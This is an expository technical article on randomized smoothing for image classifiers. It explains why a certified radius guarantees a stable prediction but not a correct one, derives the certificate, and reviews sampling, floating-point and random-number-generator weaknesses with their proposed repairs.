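# Randomized smoothing certificates: certified stability and the correctness of the predicted class

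## What a certified classifier promises

Randomized smoothing makes image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the label that comes up most often. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that label. The theorem does not guarantee that the label is correct, and much of the confusion about certified classifiers comes from assuming that it does.

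### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents the photograph as a long row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes how engineers usually build a classifier. They assume that some true rule assigns every image its proper label, collect labelled images, and search for a function that reproduces those labels as closely as possible. The true label of an image is the one that the task assigns to it, usually through human judgement. A learned function can match the true labels on nearly all ordinary photographs and still mislabel other inputs.

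An image that a network mislabels can be very close to one it labels correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of altered photographs, AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The problem persists more than a decade later, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a picture of a panda that the network no longer recognises.

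The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which explains the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total then changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so with a hundred thousand pixels the tiny shifts add up to a large change. A shift of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the predicted class from "panda" to "gibbon".

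Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than an adversarial change of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and half the images were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Randomized smoothing makes use of this difference between random and adversarial changes.

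An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if it lies within some small distance of the original x and f(x′) differs from f(x). This definition compares two predictions and does not use the true label. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, explain that an attack really succeeds only if a person would give both images the same label and the classifier gets the altered one wrong. They add that nobody knows how to check automatically whether a person would label the images the same. Researchers therefore check the classifier's output and report the size of the change, using a small distance as a proxy for the person's judgment.

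Work on smoothing usually measures that distance with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) counts the full range of brightness, 255 steps in an ordinary image file, as 1. On this scale, a change with a norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, which would show as a glaring dot. It could also alter ten pixels by 80 steps each, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would alter each value by less than one step, which nobody could see.

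### Empirical and certified defences

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this result measures resistance to only that attack. Another defense, distillation, retrained a network on its own confidence scores. Cao and Gong report that a later attack by Carlini and Wagner defeated it every time.

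Cohen and colleagues call defences of this kind empirical. At most, we can say that a specific attack failed to change such a model's prediction. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues call these defences "best effort" in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), and observe that attackers broke most of them, sometimes within months.

A certified defence comes with a proof that the predicted label stays the same under every change to the input up to a stated size, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. Exact certification methods determine whether any change of that size would alter the label, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Conservative methods, which include randomized smoothing, either certify that no such change exists or give no answer. They sometimes give no answer even when no such change exists, so a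 failure to certify is not evidence of an attack. Most conservative methods also depended on the network's internal design, and before smoothing none of them worked on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### An image, a cloud and a vote

To classify a photograph of a dog, randomized smoothing might make a thousand copies and add a different random amount, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to every pixel of every copy. The copies are then scattered around the original in the space of all possible images. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. If it labels 900 copies "dog", 60 "wolf" and the rest something else, the prediction is "dog".

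The terms of the field attach to this picture as follows.

- The ordinary classifier that labels each noisy copy is the **base classifier**, f.
- The standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel is the **noise level**, σ.
- The **smoothed classifier**, g, returns the class that f gives most often under this noise.
- The **top-class probability**, p_A, is the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy. The 900 votes in 1,000 are an estimate of it.
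- A **certificate** is a statement that g's prediction is constant within a stated distance of the input, and the **certified radius**, R, is that distance in the ℓ2 norm.
- **Abstention** is the outcome in which the votes are too divided for the procedure to return a class.

An attacker who slightly changes the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the vote shares cannot change much, however erratically f's output varies from copy to copy. A class with a large enough lead must stay ahead, so the certified radius grows with both the noise level and the size of the lead. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

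Nothing in this reasoning depends on how f works inside. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property and says it lets the method work with any classifier without modification. But certifying one input typically takes tens of thousands of runs of the base classifier, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), who are among those still working to reduce this computation.

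Because the procedure counts only a sample of votes, it can issue a false certificate, meaning that g's prediction is not constant within the certified radius. The failure probability, α, is the chance, over the random noise samples, that this happens. Cohen and colleagues set α at 0.1% in most of their experiments. A wrong label does not make a certificate false in this sense, so α does not limit how often the procedure certifies wrong labels.

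### Constant is not the same as correct

A model that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, because no change to an image, however large, alters its answer. It also labels every noisy copy "cat", so randomized smoothing will certify its answer for any image. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, one of them cats, it is wrong nine times in ten. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, a model that favours the same class with a fixed score of 0.75 for every input. That model too would be certified at every point and have low accuracy.

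A certificate establishes that the prediction is stable, meaning that it does not change within a region around the input. For the prediction to be semantically correct as well, meaning that it equals the true label, f must give noisy copies of the input that label more often than any other. Counting votes cannot show whether f does this, because the count contains only f's answers and not the true label.

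Researchers can test stability and correctness together when they know the true labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of labelled test inputs that g classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r, so a misclassified image counts as a failure however large its radius. Lecuyer and colleagues measured how many of the certified predictions are right, which is closer to what a user encounters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their system certified a little over 60% of its predictions to a radius of 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. About one certified prediction in sixteen was wrong, even though the mathematics contained no error.

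### From heuristic to tight bound

Majority voting was used as a defense against adversarial examples before anyone had proved a guarantee for it. Cao and Gong took adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 and sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each, in which every pixel can vary by up to a fixed amount. For most of the versions, the classifier labelled the majority of the points 0. Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial examples lie close to the border between classes, and proposed labelling every image by such a majority vote, a method they called region-based classification. It cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks from 100% to under 20% on digits and under 7% on CIFAR-10.

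Cao and Gong's defence was still empirical, because they had no theorem giving a distance within which the vote was safe. An attacker who knew about the vote could push the altered image further past the border, and doubling the change could raise the attack's success rate on digits to as much as 64%.

The first guarantee came from privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise to computations on a database so that altering one record can shift the probabilities of the results only by a bounded amount. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise bounds how far a small change to the image can shift the average scores, and the leading label is ahead by more than that bound, no such change can put another label in the lead. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet, where its certified accuracy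 was 59% against changes with a norm below 0.09.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) improved the bound by using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the votes on the original and altered images. This gave larger radii from the same votes. Both guarantees were still loose, meaning g was always more stable than the certified radius indicated.

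In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius and showed that it is the largest the vote probabilities alone can guarantee. For any change beyond it, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction flips. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Their analysis no longer involved differential privacy, so they dropped the name PixelDP and called the operation randomized smoothing.

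### Two meanings of "region"

In Cao and Gong's work, a region is a neighbourhood in input space, or a set of whole images close to the one in question. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) uses the word in the same way when it defines a certifiably robust classifier as one that predicts the same label "in a certain region around an input example". Other authors mean part of a single image. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) use the word for a patch of pixels with a natural outline, such as an animal's head, and the attacker alters only that patch.

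Both meanings of "region" can apply to one attack. By repainting only the dog's head, an attacker may move the photograph out of the neighbourhood that its certificate covers. Calling the patch of pixels an "image region" and the set of nearby images a "region around the input" distinguishes the two. An ℓ2 certificate covers a change to any image region, whether the head or the background, provided the change's ℓ2 norm is below R.

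### How people read the word "certified"

Nobody has verified that a "certified" label is correct, though a user who sees the word may well suppose that somebody has. Cullen and colleagues argue that the word, together with talk of guarantees, suggests an absolute improvement in security, and that a team which believes this may see no need for other safeguards. They call the result "security theater". They accept that partial protection is better than none, and object mainly to how researchers present the guarantee. Their focus on presentation seems right, since the theorem itself is sound.

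Some specialists also confuse stability with correctness. Li and colleagues prove that the most probable class stays the same within their bound, but then write that any adversarial sample within it "can be classified correctly", which follows only if the original prediction was correct. The same mistake appears in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026), which describes the smoothed classifier as having an "accurate prediction" throughout the certified radius.

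Attackers can exploit the assumption that a certified label is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presented altered images that look natural but receive valid certificates for wrong labels, known as spoofed certificates. Vo and colleagues therefore advise anyone deploying such a system to be cautious about treating a certificate as a sign of a correct label, even when the radius is large.

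## How the certificate is computed

A certificate depends on the image, the noise level σ and the labels that the base classifier f gives to noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues provided both parts of the method, a formula that turns vote probabilities into a radius and a sampling procedure that estimates those probabilities with a controlled risk of error.

### The radius formula

Let p_A be the top-class probability and p_B the probability of the runner-up, the class that f gives second most often on noisy copies. According to Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier g keeps its prediction under every change whose ℓ2 norm is below

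R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit.

If there are only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), and the formula shortens to

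R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also valid with many classes, because the runner-up has probability at most 1 − p_A, but it gives a smaller radius. For example, if f labels noisy copies of the dog photograph "dog" with probability 0.90 and "wolf" with probability 0.06, and σ is 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.71 and the short form gives 0.64.

At the same noise level, the short formula gives a radius of zero for a p_A of 0.5, about 0.42 for 0.8, and about 1.16 for 0.99. The theorem still holds if we replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound. We need these bounds because nobody can compute either probability exactly for a neural network.

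### Proof for two classes

An attacker adds a change δ to the image x. Let X be a noisy copy of x, drawn from a Gaussian centred on x, and let Y be a noisy copy of the altered image, drawn from a Gaussian of the same width centred on x + δ. We know only that f gives class A to X with probability p_A, and we need to show that f gives A to Y with probability above one half. Since f could be any function, the proof has to cover the worst case, which is the function that gives A to X with probability p_A but gives A to Y as rarely as possible.

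1. **Compare the two clouds.** At any point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is exp[(δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²]. The term δᵀ(z − x) grows as z moves away from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio depends on nothing else about z, and it rises steadily in that direction.

2. **Build the worst classifier.** The points that f labels A must have total probability p_A under X. To make them as improbable as possible under Y, choose the points where the ratio is lowest. They form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to δ. Under X, the quantity δᵀ(X − x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. The half-space H = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)} therefore has probability exactly p_A.

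3. **Check that no other classifier is worse.** Let S be any other set with probability at least p_A under X, and let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. Points in S but outside H have a ratio above t, so their probability under Y is at least t times their probability under X. Points in H but outside S have a ratio of at most t, so their probability under Y is at most t times their probability under X. Under X, the part of S outside H is at least as probable as the part of H outside S. The same must then hold under Y, so Y falls in S at least as often as in H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

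4. **Shift the Gaussian.** Under Y, the quantity δᵀ(Y − x) has the same standard deviation, σ‖δ‖, but its mean is ‖δ‖². The probability that Y falls in H is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

5. **Require a majority.** This probability exceeds one half exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more than two classes, the runner-up class also occupies a half-space in the worst case, on the side toward which the attack δ moves the input. The attack raises the runner-up's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) and lowers A's. The two probabilities are equal when ‖δ‖ reaches the radius R in the full formula.

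No step uses the true label. A stands for whichever class wins the vote. If f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph "wolf", then A is "wolf", the proof still holds, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16. The radius would be the same if the correct label had won 99% of the vote.

### Why the radius cannot be larger

The vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius (Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues). This follows from the proof above, because for any change δ larger than R, f could be the half-space H, and g's prediction would then flip. The changes for which the votes let us rule out a flip therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Guaranteeing a larger radius requires knowing more about f.

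A particular network may be much more stable than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues give two extreme examples. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and R is the exact distance to the boundary between the classes. In the other example, f classifies points on the number line, giving class −1 inside an interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. The interval is sized so that noise added to zero lands inside it slightly less than half the time. Noise added to any other point lands inside even less often, so g gives class 1 everywhere, and no change to the input can alter its prediction. Yet the certified radius at zero can be arbitrarily small, because p_A there can be arbitrarily close to one half. A small radius is therefore no evidence that an adversarial example lies nearby.

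### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. With their usual settings it works as follows.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability from this count. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
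4. Abstain if the bound is one half or less. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The second step needs fresh copies because a class may lead the first count by chance, and reusing the same votes would then overstate its probability. Picking the wrong candidate does little harm because the procedure then nearly always abstains. A class other than the one g predicts has a true probability of at most one half, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α.

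The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Roughly, it is the smallest value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. If the dog photograph gets 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.87 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.56. A known probability of 0.9 would give a radius of 0.64. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.897 and the radius to 0.63.

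CERTIFY uses the short formula, which treats all the remaining votes as if they belonged to one rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this usually reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of those votes tend to go to a single runner-up. On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

A faster procedure, PREDICT, returns g's class without a radius. It compares the two leading classes and abstains if a lead of that size could plausibly arise by chance between equally likely classes. When 100 votes are divided between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class for a 67 to 33 split but abstains for 66 to 34. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can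 force it to abstain more often.

Taking more samples helps determine which class g predicts, but that prediction may still be wrong. With 100 copies, PREDICT gave the correct label for 65% of the images and a wrong one for 23%. With 10,000 copies, it gave the correct label for 69% and a wrong one for 30%. The extra sampling reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which about four became correct answers and seven became wrong ones. In almost all of the wrong cases, PREDICT correctly identified the class that g predicts.

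### The ceiling that sampling sets

Even unanimous votes cannot prove that p_A is 1. If the true probability of a class is p, all n votes go to it with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest radius that n samples can certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the largest radius is as follows.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
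|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

The model that labels everything "cat" is stable at every distance, but at this noise level 100,000 samples certify it only to a radius of 1.91. Ten times as many samples would add about 0.25. Raising σ increases this maximum radius in proportion, to 3.81 at σ = 1, provided f can still recognise the noisier copies. This limit is also why plots of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at a certain radius.

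### Tighter bounds and fewer samples

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that n votes can produce only n + 1 different counts, so the error rate can equal α for only a few values of p_A. For any p_A above α^(1/n), the bound never exceeds p_A, so the error rate is zero rather than the permitted α. Voráček's version uses one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring counts, which makes the error rate exactly α. He proves that no other valid bound is less conservative. The gain is largest near the ceiling but is modest even there, since a mid-range random number raises the 1.91 in the table to about 1.92.

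Adaptive sampling saves much more. Often the user only wants to know whether the radius reaches some fixed r, that is, whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ). A few hundred votes may be enough to decide this, but the user cannot check the ordinary bound after every vote and stop once it clears the threshold, because each check adds another chance of error. Voráček solves this with an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of p_A, a gambler bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were the true one. If it is, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000, so the procedure rules out any value for which this happens. It stops when all remaining values lie on one side of the threshold.

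On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 samples on average to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive scheme by Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 and 4,623. That scheme tries up to four sample sizes in turn, from 100 to 120,000, and allots a quarter of α to each. Both methods use far fewer samples on average than a fixed 100,000, but they test only one given radius and do not find the largest certifiable radius.

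Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use the full formula, which can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. For example, with p_A at 0.45, p_B at 0.20 and σ at 0.5, it gives a radius of 0.18 where CERTIFY would abstain. The formula requires an upper bound for every rival class, because any of them might be the true runner-up. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which on ImageNet leaves one part in a million for each class. Delattre and colleagues consider this correction conservative and possibly limiting when there are many classes and few samples, so they use a first batch of votes to sort the classes into a few groups: the leader, the runner-up, any other strong rivals, and everything else. They then divide α by the number of groups.

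They also report that some earlier work, including Voráček's, divided α incorrectly when bounding several classes at once, and they give a counterexample to splitting α in two. With such an error, the rate of false certificates would exceed α. This does not affect the sampling results above, because Voráček obtained those with the short formula.

Their other refinement uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change as the input moves. By Theorem 2, proving any larger radius requires further knowledge of f such as this. The worst classifier in the proof switches from A to B at a sharp boundary. Scores with a limited slope cannot change that abruptly, so a larger radius can be proved. Delattre and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because networks trained on noise, or built on models that remove noise, tend to change slowly around each input.

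This method can't treat f as a black box, and the radius is only as reliable as the bound on f's slope. Computing a network's maximum slope (its Lipschitz constant) exactly is intractable in general. The usual shortcut is to multiply separate bounds for each layer, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts the resulting bound between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰ for the deep networks common in smoothing, which is too large to be useful for certification.

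### Preparing the base classifier

Theorem 1 holds for any f, but a network trained only on ordinary photographs will usually classify noisy copies badly, because its training data contain nothing like them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noisy copy lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from the original. That is a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

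Following Lecuyer and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues use the basic remedy of adding Gaussian noise at level σ to the training images and keeping the original labels. The true labels affect a certificate only through what f learns from them during this training.

Salman and colleagues (2019) combined noise with adversarial training. They searched for a change to each training image that would mislead the smoothed classifier, then trained f on noisy copies of the changed image with its original label. The method tends to produce larger radii but somewhat lower accuracy. When Voráček and Hein tested one of these networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, it classified 56% correctly and certified the correct class at radius 1 for 34%. The corresponding figures for the noise-trained network of Cohen and colleagues were 66% and 22%.

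Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, adds a penalty when f's outputs on different noisy copies of an image disagree. The penalty depends only on agreement, so it is just as low when f gives every copy the same wrong label. f learns to predict the right class from the ordinary training loss, which uses the true label.

Horváth and colleagues (2022) use an ensemble as the base classifier, averaging the scores of several networks. The average varies less from one noisy copy to the next than a single network's scores do, so more votes go to the leading class and p_A rises. Each vote requires running every network in the ensemble, which makes their adaptive sampling scheme more useful.

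Other methods remove the noise before classification. Carlini and colleagues (2023) place a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images, in front of a classifier trained on clean photographs. Together they act as f, and neither needs retraining. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues (2022), denoises each noisy copy several times with different random seeds, classifies every restored image and counts the majority label as one vote, which multiplies the computation again.

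DensePure's extra randomness does not invalidate the certificate, because Theorem 1 allows f to be a random function. But as Voráček and Hein note, each output must be independent of earlier inputs and outputs. For example, a program that returned one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would receive false certificates.

### False certificates by chance

With α at 0.001, sampling error alone could produce up to ten false certificates on average among 10,000. Lowering α to one in a million reduces this risk, and the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5 drops only from 1.91 to 1.82.

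The limit applies to a single run of the procedure. Someone who certifies the same image many times with fresh noise and keeps the largest radius has many chances to get one that is too large. Reusing one set of noise for a batch of images saves time, and each certificate keeps its own guarantee. But Voráček and Hein point out that the failures are then no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could cause failures on many images at once.

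### False certificates from rounding

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which in single precision keep about seven significant digits. Adding noise to a pixel value therefore rounds the result, and the rounding can leave a trace of the original value. Voráček and Hein show that a classifier can detect this trace by subtracting a known value a from the noisy pixel and adding it back. This almost always restores the noisy pixel exactly if the original value was a, whereas rounding often changes the last digits if it was some other value.

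This test serves as a base classifier for a single pixel, returning class 1 if the value survives the round trip and class 0 otherwise. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 votes at a pixel value of 210/255 were for class 1. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 with a simple, loose bound and 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson. At a pixel value of 0, only 0.82 away, class 1 got 46% of the votes, so g predicted class 0. The certificate was therefore false, for a reason unrelated to α.

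Randomized smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two similar images having nearly the same distribution, and this can fail in floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein consider a CIFAR-10 image and a second version in which no value differs by more than 2/255. For about half of the 3,072 values, the chance that a noisy value from the first image could also have come from the second is at most 99%. For a whole noisy copy, the chance is at most about 2 in 10 million. Without some assumption about f, the votes on one image then carry almost no information about the votes on the other.

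They also grouped 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two classes and built a classifier that the standard procedure certified as correct to a radius of 3 on every image. Yet each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could hide such a component inside an ordinary network and pass an official robustness test, much as car makers cheated on diesel emissions tests.

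Their repair rounds each noisy pixel to a fixed grid of brightness steps and draws the grid value directly from random integers, so no untracked rounding occurs. With the noise reused across images, this took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. The one-pixel example now gets a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance at which the prediction changes. On an ordinary network, the two procedures gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other, so rounding made no visible difference when f was not designed to exploit it. The repair adds so little time that there is little reason to leave it out for images.

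Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, describe a floating-point attack that needs no specially built classifier. It looks for a change to the input whose computed norm is just within the certified radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one flips the label. On linear classifiers with random weights, which have an exact formula for the radius, the attack succeeded about half the time when the attacker could also exploit rounding in the norm, and about 5% of the time otherwise. Jin and colleagues report a success rate of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with α at 0.1%.

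Voráček and Hein could not reproduce Jin and colleagues' result on smoothing, and they suggest two explanations. Jin and colleagues appear to have accepted a simple majority vote on the altered image as proof that g's prediction had changed, without checking that the majority was too large to be due to chance. Their attack also tests many candidates, so one may win a majority by chance. Both explanations are plausible because votes near the edge of the certified radius can be almost even.

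The size of the errors also suggests that sampling luck is the cause. For the dog photograph with 90,000 votes, the binomial bound makes the radius about 0.01 smaller than the observed share would give. Jin and colleagues describe one MNIST image, with a linear classifier, where the rounding error in the radius was in the thirteenth decimal place. This comparison is not conclusive, because the one-pixel classifier shows that rounding can also act through the noise. The 2024 revision of their paper still reports the 21.11% figure. Both sides accept that rounding can produce false certificates, but whether it does so for ordinary smoothed networks remains open.

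Jin and colleagues propose a different repair, interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it and reports the lowest radius in the final range. This cut their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. They warn against subtracting a small safety margin from the radius instead, because rounding errors can accumulate beyond any margin fixed in advance.

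### Weak random number generators

The procedure also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Programs usually produce it with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic calculation whose output looks random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) examines what happens if an attacker controls this generator.

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, produces 64-bit numbers. A standard method converts each number into Gaussian noise. Eight bits select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the rest fix a position within the slice. Someone who controls these bits can therefore control the distribution of the noise.

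In their simpler attack, Dahiya and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with another distribution, which distorted the results badly but was fairly easy to detect. In the covert attack, they altered one in every 64 bits from the random number generator. This could overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. Dahiya and colleagues recommend updating those tests for machine learning.

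Such tampering has happened in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a random number generator that became the default in a commercial encryption library. Voráček and Hein's floating-point repair does not protect against this tampering, because it assumes a fair coin.

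## Reading a certificate with and without the true label

A certified radius supports much weaker conclusions without the true label than with it. Suppose the noise generator is sound, rounding causes no trouble, and the procedure returns "dog, radius 0.64" for a photograph. The person who receives this output usually doesn't have the true label. Researchers who test a smoothed classifier do, and nearly all published results depend on it.

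### What the output establishes

Besides certifying that the prediction is stable, the output "class c, radius R" lets a reader who knows σ compute a minimum vote share for c. Solving the short formula for the probability shows that f assigns c to at least a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies. A radius of 0.64 corresponds to a share of 0.90 at σ = 0.5, but only 0.74 at σ = 1.0. Because the radius is this share expressed as a distance, it gives the reader no other information about the image.

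Cullen and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that a certificate may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so its existence does not reveal whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example classifier returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 everywhere, so every input has a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67σ, or 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Estimating the probability from 100,000 votes lowers this only to about 0.66σ. Certificates for wrong predictions have the same radii as those for correct ones, apart from sampling noise.

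The example proves the theorem, so correctness cannot be deduced from a certificate alone. For a particular trained network, large radii may still accompany correct labels more often than small radii do. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may tend to get smaller radii, because they lie close to the border between classes, but they call this "only a heuristic" with no theory behind it. In their view, a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. That goes a little too far, because a user who has checked the classifier on labelled data can treat the radius as statistical evidence. A missing certificate is also ambiguous, because ordinary images near a class border fail to get one too.

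### Which inputs receive certificates

A certified input may be any of the following.

- An unaltered image that g labels correctly. The nearest input with a different label may be an adversarial example, or it may be an image that really belongs to another class.
- An unaltered image that g labels wrongly. The nearest input with a different label may be one that g gets right.
- An image that an attacker has altered so that g labels it wrongly. A further change may lead back to the correct label or on to another wrong one.

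Researchers often describe the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues point out that this description assumes the prediction is correct, which researchers can check in their experiments and a deployed system cannot. Without the label, the radius bounds only the distance to the nearest change of class. (Even for a correct prediction, the true label may change inside the certified ball.)

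When the predicted label is wrong, stability makes the error harder to detect. If g classifies a photograph of a dog as a wolf with a certified radius of 1.16, it also classifies every copy altered by less than that radius as a wolf, so rerunning it on a slightly retouched version will not expose the error.

### How far a spoofed image must lie from its source

Certificates limit what an attacker can achieve with small changes. Let x be a source image that g correctly labels A, with certified radius R. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, for which the procedure returns a different class B with radius R′. Then the ℓ2 distance between x and x′ is at least R + R′.

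If D were smaller than R + R′, the point a fraction R/(R + R′) of the way along the straight line from x to x′ would be DR/(R + R′) from x. This is less than R, so g would have to return A there. The same point would be DR′/(R + R′) from x′, which is less than R′, so g would also have to return B there. Since g returns only one class at each point, D must be at least R + R′, so the two certified balls can touch but not overlap.

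The rule applies only if both certificates come from the same base classifier and noise level, because a different σ defines a different smoothed classifier g. Each certificate has at most probability α of being false, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is 99.8% at the usual α = 0.001.

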